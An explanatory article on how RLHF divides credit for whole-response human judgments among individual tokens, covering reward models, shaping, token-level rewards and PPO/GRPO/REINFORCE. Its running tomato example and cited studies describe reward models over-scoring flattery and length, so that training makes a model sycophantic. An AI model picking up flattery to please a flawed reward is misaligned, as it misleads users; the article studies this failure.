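# Assigning credit to individual tokens from whole-response human judgments

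## What does it mean to give a token credit for a judgment of the whole response?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The extended text is the input to the next step. Researchers who train such models call the model a *policy*, meaning a rule for assigning these probabilities, and write it π. Training changes a model's behaviour only by changing these probabilities.

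Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts language models to fit people's preferences. People read complete responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. The mark applies to the whole response, which can easily run to several hundred tokens, but the update that follows has to raise or lower the probability of each token by some amount. Working out those amounts is a case of the *credit assignment problem*, which Marvin Minsky posed in 1961. A success follows from many decisions, and a learner has to divide the credit among them.

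### From preferences to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe for RLHF in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples until it follows instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that gives a whole response a single score. Finally, they have the language model answer new prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the model behind the standard version of this recipe, and about 31,000 for the last step. Developers now put leading models through many more rounds of training, and combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

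The data consists of *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. Judges often produce many pairs at once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a judge ranks four to nine responses from best to worst and the developers extract every pair from the ranking, so nine responses yield 36 pairs.

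To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_w)}}{e^{R(x,y_w)}+e^{R(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

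The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that shifting every score by an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A score of 5 is therefore meaningful only once we specify which response scores 0.

### A response in three parts

A small constructed example will make the rest easier to follow. Someone asks whether a tomato is a fruit, and the model's response has three parts: a flattering opener F ("What a wonderful question!"), a correct answer A ("Botanically, yes.") and a closing explanation L ("It grows from the flower and holds the seeds."). Each part is really several tokens long, but for simplicity each will count as one decision. Suppose that a developer deletes some of the parts and runs the reward model on whatever is left,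 with these results:

| Parts kept | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| F | 1 |
| A | 2 |
| L | 0 |
| F and A | 3 |
| A and L | 4 |
| F and L | 1 |
| F, A and L | 5 |

The opener, F, adds 1 wherever it appears. The explanation adds nothing without the answer and 2 with it. In this example, we assume the human judge likes the response equally well with or without F. Perhaps flattering openers often appeared with good answers in the training data, and the reward model learned to associate the two. Whatever the cause, the model wrongly predicts that people will choose the full response over the version without F 73% of the time, when the judge in the example would choose each version half the time.

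### From the score to a new policy

If developers simply maximised the score, the policy could drift into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are no longer reliable. So they keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the new policy for straying from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

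The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses that the new policy generates, of the log of the ratio between the new policy's probability for the response and the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows without limit when the new policy favours responses that have almost no probability under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets it move further away to increase its score.

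This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so developers use algorithms that don't need it. PPO and GRPO are general reinforcement learning algorithms that maximise whatever reward they are given, in this case the reward model's score. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model.

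The full tomato response scores 5 and the version without F scores 4, so the optimum multiplies the odds of the flattering version over the plain one by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak enough, one point that the judge never meant to give makes flattery a strong habit in the model.

None of these formulas refers to individual tokens. Lambert calls this setup bandit-style, after the slot machines of probability theory, because the policy produces an entire response, like pulling one lever, and gets one reward.

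### Writing as a sequence of decisions

The model writes its response one token at a time, though, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the process at that level. The *state* at step $t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, the *action* is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. The usual form of RLHF then gives the reward model's score only when the model ends its response. (In PPO each token also receives a small KL penalty, which the arithmetic below leaves out.) Rafailov and colleagues call it a contradiction of sorts that developers fit the reward to whole responses while the algorithm learns and optimises per token.

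One could instead give each token its own reward and use the Bradley–Terry formula to compare the two responses' total rewards. The formula depends only on these totals, so a judgment doesn't determine the individual token rewards.

What can bridge the gap between a final score and an early token is expectation. The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the average score the policy will go on to get if it continues from there. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the same average given that the next token is $a$. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

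$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The advantage measures how much choosing a given token raises or lowers the expected score. Its average over the policy's choices in any state is zero, because $V$ is the average of $Q$.

In the tomato response, the advantage of opening with F depends on how often the policy does so. Suppose it opens with F nine times out of ten and always goes on to write A and L. Its expected score before it writes anything is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. Opening with F raises that to 5, an advantage of 0.1, and skipping F lowers it to 4, an advantage of −0.9. If the policy opens with F only half the time, its expected score at the start is 4.5 and the advantage of F is 0.5. That is five times as large, even though the response, the judge and the reward model are the same.

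### Four quantities called credit

Reinforcement learning has no agreed mathematical definition of credit. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) found that researchers share Minsky's informal idea of credit but measure different things. The survey lists nine measures of an action's influence, including advantage. It also gives a simple example of how an action can be part of a success without contributing to it. In the example, an agent's first move alone decides whether it wins. Every later move in a winning game is part of an optimal course of play, but any other move would have done as well. Similarly, an excellent response can contain many tokens that did not contribute to its quality.

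"Credit" has an even wider range of meanings with human preferences, because a person and a reward model come between the text and the update. People use the word for at least four quantities.

**What the human judge reacted to.** For F this is zero, by stipulation. For real judges it is hard to find out, and asking them only partly helps. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, with the model and the other measured features held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and the language of refusals and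 disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. The survey had not asked about any of these features. People who said that a quality mattered more to them did not, on average, give detectably more weight to the textual feature meant to capture it.

People may still know their own taste. The same participants favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on the quality in question, and those who had asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. But they seem unable to translate the qualities they care about into features of the text, which token credit would require. These associations also come from responses that differed in many ways at once, so length may partly stand in for thoroughness. And length is not a property of any one token, so even a judge who openly rewards it has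 not said which words earned the reward.

Records of how judges read offer another kind of hint. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs preference labels with word-level estimates of where the judge was looking. In one comparison of two answers about flavourings for beef patties, the judge's gaze concentrated on an odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon, which appeared in the answer the judge later chose. This shows where the judge's attention went, but not whether the remark helped the answer or nearly led the judge to reject it.

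**What the reward model responds to** is much easier to measure, since anyone with the model can edit a response and score it again. The table for the tomato response records such edits, and F adds a point to the reward model's score every time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did something similar with real models. They used a language model to exaggerate one feature of a response at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness. Because rewriting leaves traces of its own, they rewrote each exaggerated response back again and compared the two versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The automatic judges, which included reward models and general-purpose language models, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

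Flattery is a less clear-cut case than the constructed example might suggest. People picked the flattering version roughly 50% of the time, and reward models picked it about as often, whereas the general-purpose models picked it about 75 to 85% of the time. But reward models and people can have similar overall rates and still disagree about individual pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found substantial disagreement of this kind for flattery.

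**How much a token choice changes the expected score.** This is the quantity that the advantage measures, and it needs more than a text and a reward model. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, writes the general form as a contrast. Hold the text so far fixed. Let $a$ be the token the model chose and $a'$ an alternative drawn from some stated distribution $q$, and finish both versions under the same stated conditions ρ, which cover the policy that writes the rest, the stopping point, the reward and the handling of randomness. Then

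$$\Delta(q;\rho)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{text with } a)-R(\text{text with } a')\big].$$

On Zhang's account, changing $q$ or ρ gives a different quantity, rather than a better or worse estimate of the same one. The advantage is the special case in which the policy supplies both the alternative and the continuation.

The credit for the correct answer A depends on what follows it and what it is compared with. After writing F, the model can either write A next or leave it out. If L always follows, the scores are 5 with A and 1 without it, a difference of 4. If the response stops there, the scores are 3 and 1, a difference of 2. If L follows half the time, the difference is 3. If L always follows but the alternative is drawn from a policy that writes A nine times out of ten, the difference shrinks to 0.4, because A is usually being compared with itself. Comparing A with a wrong answer instead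 of a missing one would give another figure, but the table doesn't include the scores needed to calculate it. Each of these figures correctly measures how much A mattered under its own assumptions. One way to settle on a single number is the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

**How far an update moves the token's probability.** Wang and colleagues write the update of every major post-training method in one form. For each token, the method takes the direction of parameter change that makes the token likelier and multiplies it by a coefficient, which people often call the token's credit. In basic actor-critic methods, which learn a value estimate alongside the policy, this coefficient is the advantage. But the coefficient alone doesn't determine how far the token's probability moves, because that also depends on how likely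 the token already was.

A model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. If one treats the logits as free to move independently, a first-order calculation of the kind set out in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the change in the probability $\pi_y$ of a token $y$ after one step with learning rate η and advantage $A$:

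$$\Delta \pi_y \approx \eta A\,\pi_y\Big[(1-\pi_y)^2+\sum_{j\neq y}\pi_j^2\Big].$$

The bracket collapses as $\pi_y$ approaches one. Here is what happens to the flattering opener after a single update on a response that contains it, with η = 0.1 and with A and L certain to follow:

| Probability of F before the update | Advantage of F | Rise in the probability of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.015 |
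| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

In every row, the reward model assigns F a value of 1 and the judge assigns it 0. A policy that rarely flatters learns to do it quickly, while one that nearly always flatters barely changes.

Real logits do not move independently, because all tokens share the same parameters, and updating one token can substantially change the probabilities of others. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that the size of a single token's gradient lies between two bounds proportional to $1-\pi$, so unlikely tokens tend to produce the largest gradients. In single training steps on logic puzzles, updating only the unlikely tokens shifted the probabilities of the likely ones more than updating the likely ones directly did. Among tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75, slightly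 fewer than half became more probable after an ordinary update, so the sign of the credit predicted the direction of movement for these tokens about as well as chance.

That pattern depends partly on how often the training program reuses each batch of responses, a setting independent of both the judge and the reward model. PPO and GRPO use clipping, which drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the favoured direction since the model wrote the response. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that unlikely tokens hit this limit first. They dominate the gradient when there are few updates per batch, but with many updates, clipping removes so many of them that likely tokens dominate instead. The paper uses this to explain why two earlier studies gave opposite advice about which tokens to emphasise, because one had made 2 updates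 per batch and the other 16. These experiments used puzzles and mathematics with checkable answers rather than human preferences, but the update rule is the same.

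## Can judgments of whole responses settle what each token is worth?

Judgments of whole responses can only partly determine what each token is worth. Comparisons between complete responses can show how much better one is than another, but many ways of dividing that difference among the tokens fit the comparisons equally well.

To see this, cut the constructed tomato example down to two decisions. The model opens with either the flattering opener F or a neutral one, N ("Let's see."), which adds nothing to the score. It then either writes the correct answer A or stops. The four possible responses score 3 (F and A), 1 (F alone), 2 (N and A) and 0 (N alone). Here are three sets of token rewards that add up to exactly those scores:

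| Choice | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with F | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Writing A after F | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Stopping after F | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Opening with N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing A after N | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stopping after N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flattery adds 1 point in the first set, adds nothing in the second, and subtracts 4 points in the third, where the next choice more than offsets the loss. All three sets predict that people will pick "F and A" over "N and A" 73% of the time, and their predictions for the other five pairs are also identical, so more comparisons would not distinguish them.

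### Potential-based shaping

The three sets differ in a way that reinforcement learning researchers know well. Let Φ, the *potential*, be any function that assigns a number to the text so far. *Potential-based shaping* adds the change in Φ to the reward for each step:

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Set 3 is Set 1 with a potential of −5 for the text that consists of F alone, and 0 for every other text. Opening with F loses 5 points, and whichever token comes next gains them back. A potential of −1 instead of −5 produces Set 2.

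Over a whole response, the changes in the potential Φ add up to its value at the end minus its value at the start. Two responses to the same prompt have the same starting potential. If Φ also has the same value (usually 0) for all finished responses, their total rewards change by the same amount, and the predicted preference between them stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell had proved in 1999 that equivalent rewards have the same best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues added that they predict the same preferences.

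For text, shaping covers all of the ambiguity. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so if two sets of token rewards agree on the total for every complete response, the running difference between them is itself a potential. The judgments therefore leave one free number for every unfinished text. (DPO implicitly settles on one member of the class.)

Equivalent rewards can still train a model differently, because training stops well short of the best policy. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue prompts without toxic language, using an automatic toxicity detector to score the text. One version of the model got a single reward at the end, while the other got a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. Those drops add up to the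 final reward apart from a constant, so the second scheme is a shaped version of the first. The most toxic of four continuations scored 0.192 on average before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards.

Shaping does not change a token's advantage, because it lowers the value of a state and the value of every action in it by the same Φ, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the policy opens with F half the time and always writes A next, the advantage of F is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 under all three sets, including the one that gives F a reward of −4. So if judgments determined the score of every complete response, they would also determine the advantage of every token for a given policy.

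To settle what each token is worth, the scores of whole responses have to be right in size as well as in order, because an early token can lead to many different responses and its value is an average over them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. A perfectly consistent judge who compares outcomes will rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is better on average only if the win is worth 11. In the Bradley–Terry model, the sizes of the differences between scores come from how often judges choose the lower-scoring response, so credit for early tokens depends on human inconsistency having the form that the model assumes.

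### Scores for unfinished text

The free numbers cause practical trouble when a program has to score an unfinished response. In reward-guided text generation, developers leave the language model unchanged and steer it with a reward model. At each step, the program adds each of the most likely next tokens to the text so far, scores the results and favours the tokens that score well. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the reward model has learned only from complete responses.

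Their Theorem 1 shows that such a model may give a partial response any score. The proof writes the score of each partial response as the sum of its token rewards. Training constrains these sums only for complete responses, which leaves more unknowns than equations. One valid solution gives the last token the entire score and every earlier token zero. A program that used this solution would not steer the text until the last token.

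The theorem concerns what the training data determine, and a real reward model might still generalise sensibly from whole responses to fragments. In a small test, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, cut three quarters of the pairs short, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model agreed with the people on 80% of the uncut pairs, but only on 50%, 43% and 50% of the pairs cut to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, which is about chance. These figures are very rough because there were only ten pairs at each length, and fewer after the researchers dropped ties. People may also find it hard to judge an incomplete summary.

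Their remedy is to train on the beginnings of responses too. For each preference pair, the developer cuts both responses after $i$ tokens and lets the pieces inherit the label:

$$\mathcal{L}^i=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w^{1:i})-r(x,y_l^{1:i})\big).$$

At first sight this looks wrong, since the better response may not have had the better first ten words. But Lemma 2 of the paper identifies what the model estimates. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, for any two beginnings $u$ and $v$,

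$$\sigma\big(r(x,u)-r(x,v)\big)=P_{\text{data}}\big(y_1\succ y_2\mid y_1\text{ begins with }u,\;y_2\text{ begins with }v\big).$$

The score of a beginning therefore reflects how often responses in the dataset that start that way go on to win. It is a forecast, much like the value of a state, and depends on who wrote the rest of each response.

That dependence can give a token credit even when the judge ignores it. Suppose that in the training data, responses that open with F always continue with the answer A and the explanation L, while responses that open with N continue with A and L half the time and with only L the other half. The judge ignores openers, values A and L together at 4 and L alone at 0, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A response that opens with F then wins 50% of its comparisons with the good N responses and 98% of those with the bad ones, or 74% overall.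 To predict this, the model must score F about 1.05 points above N. More data of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the gap.

Training a reward model on the beginnings of responses gave mixed results when the model was used to steer text. Rashid and colleagues compared this method with ARGS, an earlier method that uses a reward model trained on complete responses. When both methods always took the top-scoring token, theirs averaged 2.06 on Reddit summaries and ARGS averaged 1.57, as scored by a separate reward model. On dialogue, both scored −0.97. Rashid and colleagues also prove that their method doesn't reproduce the best policy for whole responses, which would require summing over every possible continuation at every step.

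### Going back to the same point

Shaping is about how to divide an agreed total. The problem is worse when nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. Zhang's survey defines credit as a contrast between two versions of a text, and Zhang constructs a case in which it is impossible to know even whether that contrast is positive or negative.

Suppose an agent fetches files from a server that is in mode 0 or mode 1 with equal probability. The agent detects the mode from some signal, uses tool 0 in mode 0 and tool 1 in mode 1, and always succeeds. The log records neither the mode nor the signal. Two different worlds would produce this log. In the first, tool 1 works in both modes and tool 0 works only in mode 0, so always using tool 1 would succeed 100% of the time and always using tool 0 would succeed 50% of the time. In the second, tool 0 works in both modes and tool 1 works only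 in mode 1, so those rates are reversed. The credit for choosing tool 1 over tool 0 is therefore +½ in the first world and −½ in the second. However long the log is, we can't determine which world the agent is in from the recorded text, actions and rewards.

Going back and trying another action can settle what the chosen action is worth relative to that alternative. Zhang's positive result requires the experimenter to restore the same effective state before the choice, then run both the chosen action and an alternative drawn from a stated distribution. Both runs must continue under the same stated conditions. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the difference in expected reward between the chosen action and that alternative under those conditions.

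Restoring the state can be difficult. Feeding the old text back into a model differs slightly from resuming the original computation with its stored intermediate results and random-number state, and neither resets a website that the agent has changed. Zhang recommends running nominally identical branches several times to see how much they differ without any deliberate change. Logs alone are enough only under stronger conditions. Both actions must have occurred in the same recorded situation, and given that situation, the choice between them must be unrelated to how each would have turned out. The file-fetching agent doesn't meet the second condition because its choice depends on the hidden mode.

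A single chat response is the easy case because the state is little more than the visible text. A developer can return to the point after F, write A in one branch and stop in the other, and score both with the reward model. This would show what A contributes to the score under those conditions. A person would have to judge both branches to show what A contributes to the human judgment.

### Assumptions that pick one answer

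Developers rarely have people judge thousands of branches. To get token rewards from ordinary preference data, they have to assume something about how token rewards combine into a judgment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, compared several such assumptions. They trained a network to give each token a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, so that a score calculated from those rewards would reproduce a ranking of several responses. For a response of $T$ tokens, they tried four ways to calculate the score:

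$$\begin{aligned}
\text{sum:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_t r_t\\
\text{average:}\quad & \textstyle\frac{C}{T}\sum_t r_t\\
\text{soft maximum:}\quad & \textstyle C\tau\log\sum_t e^{r_t/\tau}\\
\text{soft minimum:}\quad & \textstyle -C\tau\log\sum_t e^{-r_t/\tau}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $C$ is the average length of the responses in the ranking, and τ controls how strongly the last two rules favour the extremes.

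The choice of rule changes how much a judgment affects each token. With a sum, a preference for a response pushes all its token rewards up equally. With a soft maximum, it pushes hardest on the tokens that already have the highest rewards. Sums also favour long responses when all rewards are positive. For example, six tokens at 0.5 add up to 3, more than the 2.7 from three tokens at 0.9, even though the shorter response has the higher average.

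Yang and colleagues tested the rules on summarising news articles and on finding a five-token prompt that helps another model classify texts. They used automatic quality measures in place of human preferences.

| Rule | News summaries (ROUGE-L, overlap with a reference summary) | Topic classification (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 38.17 | 82.8 |
| Sum | 37.93 | 82.8 |
| Soft minimum | 38.01 | 82.4 |
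| Soft maximum | 37.26 | 83.3 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that a single keyword can make a prompt work, which suits the maximum, while a few words can't make a good summary. However, the classification scores varied by more than a point between runs, so they hardly support a ranking. The soft maximum's poor result on summaries may also come from a strong length bias in the formula as written. With τ set to 2, as in their experiments, doubling the number of tokens adds 1.4 to the soft maximum before the multiplication by $C$, whereas raising every token's reward from 0 to 1 adds only 1. This bias would do no harm when every prompt has five tokens.

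An assumption can be useful without being true. In a follow-up, the group gave rewards to segments with a complete meaning, because single tokens had proved too fine a unit. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained this way with PPO, scored 45.8 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, compared with 40.8 when trained with one reward per response. This is good evidence that denser rewards helped training, but it doesn't show that people valued those segments as the network did.

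Knox and colleagues question whether people judge by summed reward at all. They propose that people respond to *regret*, meaning how far a course of action falls short of the best available one. If $A^*$ is the advantage under the best policy, the regret of a stretch of behaviour is

$$\text{regret}=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

If a walker loses a point for every step until reaching a goal, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both earn −2. The summed-reward model therefore predicts that people will choose each equally often, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the steps towards the goal.

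If people do judge by regret, their comparisons also contain more information. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify a reward function with the correct best policies. Comparisons based on summed rewards may not. For example, when all the stretches have the same length, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison, but it turns the walker's −1 per step into +1, so the best policy becomes to avoid the goal forever. When the researchers had people compare routes in a simple delivery game, the regret model predicted their choices better than the summed-reward model and led to better policies.

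None of this helps when people compare complete responses to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both stretches start in the same state, involve no chance events and run to the end. The regret of a response is then the best achievable total minus its own total, and the best achievable total is the same for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared. Regret would make a difference if people judged fragments. Complete responses at least avoid the walker's problem when their lengths differ, because adding a constant to every token's reward raises the total of a 300-token response by more than that of a 200-token one.

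### Asking people to mark the text

Another way to fill the gap is to collect more information from the judges. Wu and colleagues did this for answers to factual questions. Judges marked irrelevant or repetitive passages and false or unsupported claims, and noted missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of these three kinds of error and used all three in PPO. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary reward model on the same judges' rankings of four answers to each question.

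Marking errors and ranking answers each took about six minutes per question, although the marking covered only one answer. Judges then compared the resulting models on 200 questions. They preferred the model trained on marked errors on 61 questions (30.5%) and the model trained on rankings on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The advantage was clearer for completeness, at 19.5% against 9.5%, and the model trained on marked errors also made fewer factual mistakes. But the marks recorded each error's type as well as its location, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from location.

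The marks also did not identify individual tokens. Two workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, though they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. Wu and colleagues therefore assigned rewards to whole sentences, or to parts of sentences between commas and semicolons.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) found even less agreement. Judges highlighted what they liked and disliked in pairs of long answers and ticked reasons for each highlight. Among four judges who labelled the same 100 items, agreement was moderate on which answer was better but negligible on exact spans. The researchers point out that nobody had asked the judges to mark everything, so two people who marked different passages need not have disagreed. Still, we can infer little about a passage's worth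 from the fact that a judge left it unmarked.

Highlighting raised the average labeling time by 9%, from 419 seconds for choosing between two answers to 455 for choosing and highlighting. CH-Wang and colleagues had the original model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and used each version and its successor as a preference pair. They did not turn the highlights into token rewards. The two versions in a pair differ mainly in one place, so the preference label alone is enough to assign credit to that place. In human comparisons on 40 new prompts, the model trained on these pairs reached an Elo rating (a chess-style score based on wins and losses) of 1634, against 1465 for the model trained on ordinary choices between two answers.

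Most of that gain seems to come from having better answers to learn from. When the researchers paired each original answer directly with its final rewrite, the rating was 1612, which was not statistically significantly different from 1634. Training with DPO on the step-by-step pairs, which differ by small edits, could also make the model degenerate badly, and a different loss function worked better.

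A third approach infers local labels from what users do anyway. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind the Qwen models collected 125,528 records of software engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model read each engineer's replies and labelled the assistant's previous round of work as good, bad or neutral. A reply like "no, revert it" led to a bad label. This produced 535,737 labels. Excluding rounds with the initial task description, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% bad and only 3.5% good.

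The team trained on these labels with a variant of KTO, a method that learns from individual good and bad examples instead of pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the model solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% after plain fine-tuning on the same records. The team did not compare this with KTO on whole conversations, so the gain may come more from learning from negative examples than from knowing which round was bad.

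Another of their experiments shows how much a local label leaves undecided about the tokens it covers. Across three versions of SWE-bench, plain fine-tuning on everything the assistant had written scored 41.8% on average. Removing the negatively labelled rounds from the training signal lowered this to 37.2%, while reducing their weight by a fifth raised it to 44.4%. A round that an engineer rejects evidently contains a lot of text worth learning from. The KTO variant adds up the log-probability ratios of all the tokens in a run of rounds with the same label and compares only the total with a reference value, so credit can be divided among those tokens in any number of ways.

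## How do PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE pass one score to many tokens?

REINFORCE and GRPO weight every token in a response by the same number, so each token's contribution shows up only in the average over many responses. PPO also trains a network to estimate the value of unfinished text, which lets it give tokens different amounts of credit.

It helps to start with a method that uses no score at all. A developer can fine-tune the model on the preferred response and ignore the rejected one. The update is then

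$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} 1\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes token $a_t$ likelier. As Wang and colleagues note in their survey of post-training, the coefficient is 1 for every token, just as in pretraining. If the preferred answer about tomatoes opens with the flattering F, then F gets the same coefficient as the correct answer A.

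Many examples can still separate the two. Suppose the model wrote the responses itself and the judge ignores openers. Then F is as common in the preferred responses as in the model's responses overall, so fine-tuning doesn't change how often the model uses it overall. Correct answers are more common in the preferred responses, so the model learns to give them more often. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of averaging, with scores as weights.

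### The policy gradient

Leaving the KL penalty aside, the expected score for a prompt is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and for any probability $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. So

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

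A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of theirs, and the gradient of that sum has one term per token. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses this gradient. When applied to a language model, it samples a response, scores it, and multiplies each token's term by the whole score.

That looks too crude to work, since the score also reflects everything else in the response. But over all the ways the policy might continue after token $a_t$, the score averages out to the action value $Q(s_t,a_t)$. We can also subtract any number $b$ that doesn't depend on which token the policy chose, because

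$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Such a number is called a *baseline*. Taking $V(s_t)$ as the baseline turns $Q$ into the advantage:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Weighting every token by the same score therefore produces, on average, the same update as weighting each token by its own advantage.

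The price is noise. When a model writes text, adding a token leads to exactly one new text, so the advantage of a token is simply the change in value, $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. These changes add up over the response:

$$R(x,y)-V(s_0)=\sum_t A(s_t,a_t).$$

A token that gets the score minus the prompt's average therefore gets its own advantage plus the advantages of all the other tokens. The other tokens' advantages average out over many responses, but not within one. Each advantage averages zero whatever came before it, so advantages at different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the score. In a 500-token response, the average token's own advantage makes up 1/500 of the variance in the signal it receives. If responses are ten times as long and the spread of scores stays the same, distinguishing a typical token's advantage from the noise takes about ten times as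 many samples.

Zhang estimates that solutions to school-level maths problems take around 500 tokens, while solutions to hard competition problems take 10,000 to more than 30,000. Zhang calls giving every token equal credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses.

### Four answers about a tomato

To illustrate the averaging, suppose the policy in the constructed example opens with F half the time and with a plain opener otherwise. With either opener, it then answers correctly half the time. It always adds the explanation L, and a wrong answer scores the same as a missing one. The average score is 2.5.

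| Response | Score | Score minus average | True advantage of the opener | True advantage of the answer | GRPO advantage, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, right | 5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 | +1.21 |
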